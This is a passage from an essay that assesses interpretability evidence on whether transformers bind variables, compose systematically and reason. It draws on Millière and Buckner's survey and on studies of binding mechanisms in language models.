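The same difficulty affects tests of compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar elements. Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers do almost perfectly when a test puts known words into familiar structures, but fail almost completely when it requires new structures, such as more deeply nested phrases. Later work traced some of these failures to superficial features of the tests. The survey therefore turns to mechanisms and cites the variable-binding network as evidence that transformers can learn systematic computation.

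Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks either fail to be systematic or merely implement a classical architecture. This evidence counts against the first possibility. Millière and Buckner leave the second open, though Millière went further in his own earlier work and called the structure non-classical.

The experiment partly supports both sides. The name and the number at the end of a line occupy separate subspaces that researchers can swap independently, much like classical constituents. But the network fails on a program with two assignments, which a classical interpreter that handled long programs would not do. Predicting that failure requires knowing about the line-1 heuristic, which is not part of the classical description. Millière and Buckner note that trained networks rarely match a simple algorithm exactly, though an approximate match can still yield good predictions. If the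 match here is approximate, the classical description explains much of the network's success but little of its failure, so "mere implementation" is too strong.

### Does it reason?

The experiment is irrelevant under some accounts of reasoning. The philosopher Paul Boghossian, for example, holds that a reasoner must take the premises to justify the conclusion, and no result about attention heads could show that a network does this. For accounts that define reasoning by the kind of computation involved, Millière and Buckner use a distinction that Shea introduced in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (2021).

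A content-specific computation ties particular inputs to particular outputs. A network that labels pictures maps some images to "train" and others to "cherry", and one can infer almost nothing about which images to label "cherry" from which ones to label "train". A non-content-specific computation works in the same way whatever its inputs are about, as when "Q" is inferred from "if P then Q" and "P". Shea applies the distinction to patterns of activation across many units. At the level of single units, every network performs the same kind of arithmetic on all its inputs, so this uniformity can't determine whether a computation is content-specific.

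Millière and Buckner call the network's procedure for following chains "a clear case of noncontent-specific computation". The evidence supports this description, at least for programs whose answers are below the top lines. The network handled pairings of letters and digits that were missing from its training data, and one attention head copied numbers at two different hops.

They also describe training as a move from content-bound heuristics to a content-independent mechanism. This is harder to accept, because the line-1 heuristic isn't content-specific either, by the description above. It copies whatever digit is on the first line, whichever variables the program contains. Its defect is that it ignores the query. Non-content-specific computation is therefore a weak criterion for reasoning, since even a crude shortcut can meet it.

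As Millière and Buckner explain, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2018) use the term "bare inferential transition" for a non-content-specific computation that meets two further conditions. Its inputs must be discursive representations, which have parts arranged as in a language, and it must follow a logical rule geared towards preserving truth. Fodor and Pylyshyn's rule for inferring "P" from "P and Q" is an example.

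Millière and Buckner leave open whether the network meets this standard. In its favour, the step from b = 8 and q = b to q = 8 is valid if we read the lines as equations. The case for a discursive format is weaker. The network has reusable codes for variable names, and Zhao and Du found similar codes in their experiments, where all occurrences of a variable across 1,000 random programs formed a tight cluster. But a name and a number stored at the same position look more like a row in a table than a sentence. Millière and Buckner also ask whether the procedure is as robust as a built-in logical rule. The failures on line 1 suggest that the network as a whole is less robust.

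Buckner defends a less demanding account of inference, which requires neither language-like representations nor strict logic. On this account, a language model reasons only if general procedures that are sensitive to structure guide its computations. The variable-binding network plausibly has at least one such procedure.

### From a toy network to language models

Millière and Buckner take the experiment to suggest that the architectural biases of transformers are sufficient for computations such as variable binding to emerge from statistical learning. This overstates the role of the architecture, because networks trained on simpler programs in the early experiments by Wu and colleagues learned shortcuts instead.

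In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) varied the data and the architecture separately. Their networks learned to complete patterns of arbitrary tokens. For example, the correct continuation of "pen hat" is "pen" after "fig cup fig", but "hat" after "fig cup cup". To test whether a network represented the abstract roles in these patterns, Li and Webb replaced its average activation for one role with its average for the other and counted how often the answer switched.

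The answer almost never switched with 200 training examples but always did with 100,000. Transformers trained on data in which each token appeared in only one role scored almost perfectly on similar examples, but their answers almost never switched. The answers of a plain network without attention, trained on varied data, switched every time. The same was true on a second task that required binding entities to attributes.

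Varied data therefore seem to matter more than the transformer's design. This supports Millière's basic point that statistical learning can produce such mechanisms, though Li and Webb do not know how the plain network implements them. It also means we can't use an experiment with specially designed programs to determine what a model learns from ordinary text.

Studies of pretrained language models offer more direct evidence. In 2023 Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt described "binding IDs", vectors that a model adds to its representations of things that belong together. If a text puts a rabbit in box R and a sock in box S, the rabbit and box R share one ID and the sock and box S share another. Wu and colleagues report that Feng and Steinhardt found this mechanism in every sufficiently large model in the Pythia and LLaMA families, and that they could transfer the IDs from one task to another.

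In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) found a process that resembles following a reference in a computer's memory. The model makes two copies of a reference. It stores one copy, the address, beside information it may need later, and the other, the pointer, at a later token. Attention then matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the information.

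Prakash and colleagues tested Llama-3-70B on stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. In the original story, the first drink is beer, the second is coffee, and the correct answer is coffee. In the counterfactual story, the correct answer is tea, the first drink. The researchers replaced the vector at the final colon in the model's run on the original story with the one from its run on the counterfactual. When they did this in layers after 56, the model answered tea, so the vector already held the retrieved word. In layers 34 to 52, the model answered beer, which is correct for neither story. The vector there must have carried a pointer to the first drink, which the model then looked up in the original story. The researchers used only stories that the model had answered correctly, so the result explains how it gets answers right but doesn't measure how reliably it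 does so.

These pointers record order of appearance, whereas the variable-binding network looks up variables by name. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, show that order alone becomes unreliable in long lists. Take the text "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" with a question about what Tim loves. The researchers patched in the final vector from a text in which Ann comes second and loves pie, with a question about Ann. Each possible mechanism predicts a different answer:

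| Mechanism | What the patched vector carries | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second place in the list | jam |
| Lexical | the name Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | a direct pointer to "pie" | pie |

When the text contained 20 pairs or groups, the positional mechanism dominated for those at the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of one model's behaviour, and the other two mechanisms mattered more. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found such mixtures of mechanisms in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Language models thus bind entities, but how they retrieve an entity depends partly on where it appears, unlike in an ordinary addressable memory.

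Models also differ in how they handle changes to bindings. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) examines how models process texts in which two boxes swap contents. The models left their record of the boxes unchanged after the swap and applied the swap when a question required it. The relevant attention heads carried the binding information differently in Google's Gemma models than in Meta's Llama models, so a mechanism found in one model family may not work the same way in another.

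*Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026), the study closest to the original task, cites the work of Wu and colleagues as a close precedent. It examines chains of variable assignments in pretrained models. By default, these models carry out only a short computation on such chains, but they can carry out a longer one with a small trained addition to their otherwise frozen weights. The models may therefore have a competence that their ordinary performance hides. However, the addition was trained on the task, so it may have supplied part of that competence.

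Even when a model has learned a general mechanism, that mechanism may not determine its answers. Millière and Buckner cite a study by Kim and colleagues (2025), who found that language models can form a content-independent circuit for syllogisms, but that world knowledge encoded elsewhere in the model can override it, especially when the logically correct answer conflicts with that knowledge. Similarly, people more readily accept an invalid syllogism if its conclusion is believable. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) sensibly conclude from such cases that we should ask which mechanisms a model uses for a given task, because sophisticated ones coexist with crude ones.

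### Must competence resemble ours?

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for denying a model's competence on the grounds that people do the task differently, even while granting that the model has a general procedure. In their example, a system with a general algorithm for addition is competent even if no human adds that way, while a system that looks up sums in a memorised table is not, because it can't handle new cases.

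A critic can argue that humans are the only undisputed example of language-driven cognition, so we have nothing else to compare models with. Millière and Rathkopf accept human abilities as a starting point for studying models, but not as necessary conditions for cognition. If we defined an ability partly by its physical implementation in humans, no experiment could show that a computer had it.

Millière and Rathkopf show that a model isn't incompetent just because it works differently from a person, but they make competence depend on how general the model's procedure is. By that standard, the variable-binding network's competence is real but limited. Its procedure fails on very short programs, which counts against it whether or not a person would use the same procedure. Millière and Rathkopf also warn against the opposite error of projecting human abilities onto a mechanism.

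### Can the network's states be wrong?

Another objection is to the claim that the network represents anything. An intervention can show that a pattern of activation causes an answer, but the pattern is a representation only if it can also be wrong. Millière and Buckner illustrate the problem with the example of a frog whose neural state responds to flies and occasionally to bees. If the state represented whatever causes it, it would represent "fly or bee" and could never be wrong.

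Many theories hold that what a state represents depends on its function, meaning what it is supposed to indicate given the history that selected it. That history is evolution for a frog and training for a network. On this view, there is a good case that the variable-binding network's number components have the function of carrying a variable's value, because training shaped them by how well they helped predict the answer.

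Millière and Buckner describe a further check for a model that gives a singular subject a plural verb. If a probe decodes "plural" from the model's activations, and changing them to encode "singular" corrects the verb, then a misrepresentation probably caused the error. Wu and colleagues changed stored values, but not to correct a wrong answer. The network's errors on short programs would be suitable for this check. Millière and Buckner acknowledge that even a successful correction would presuppose a theory of what the state is supposed to represent.

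In the variable-binding experiment, a number in the network's residual stream can represent at most a value in a program, because the programs don't refer to anything outside themselves. The experiment therefore can't test a claim that Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière have made about language models and the outside world. They argue that tuning models on human preferences can lead them to represent the world, because this training selects for factual accuracy.
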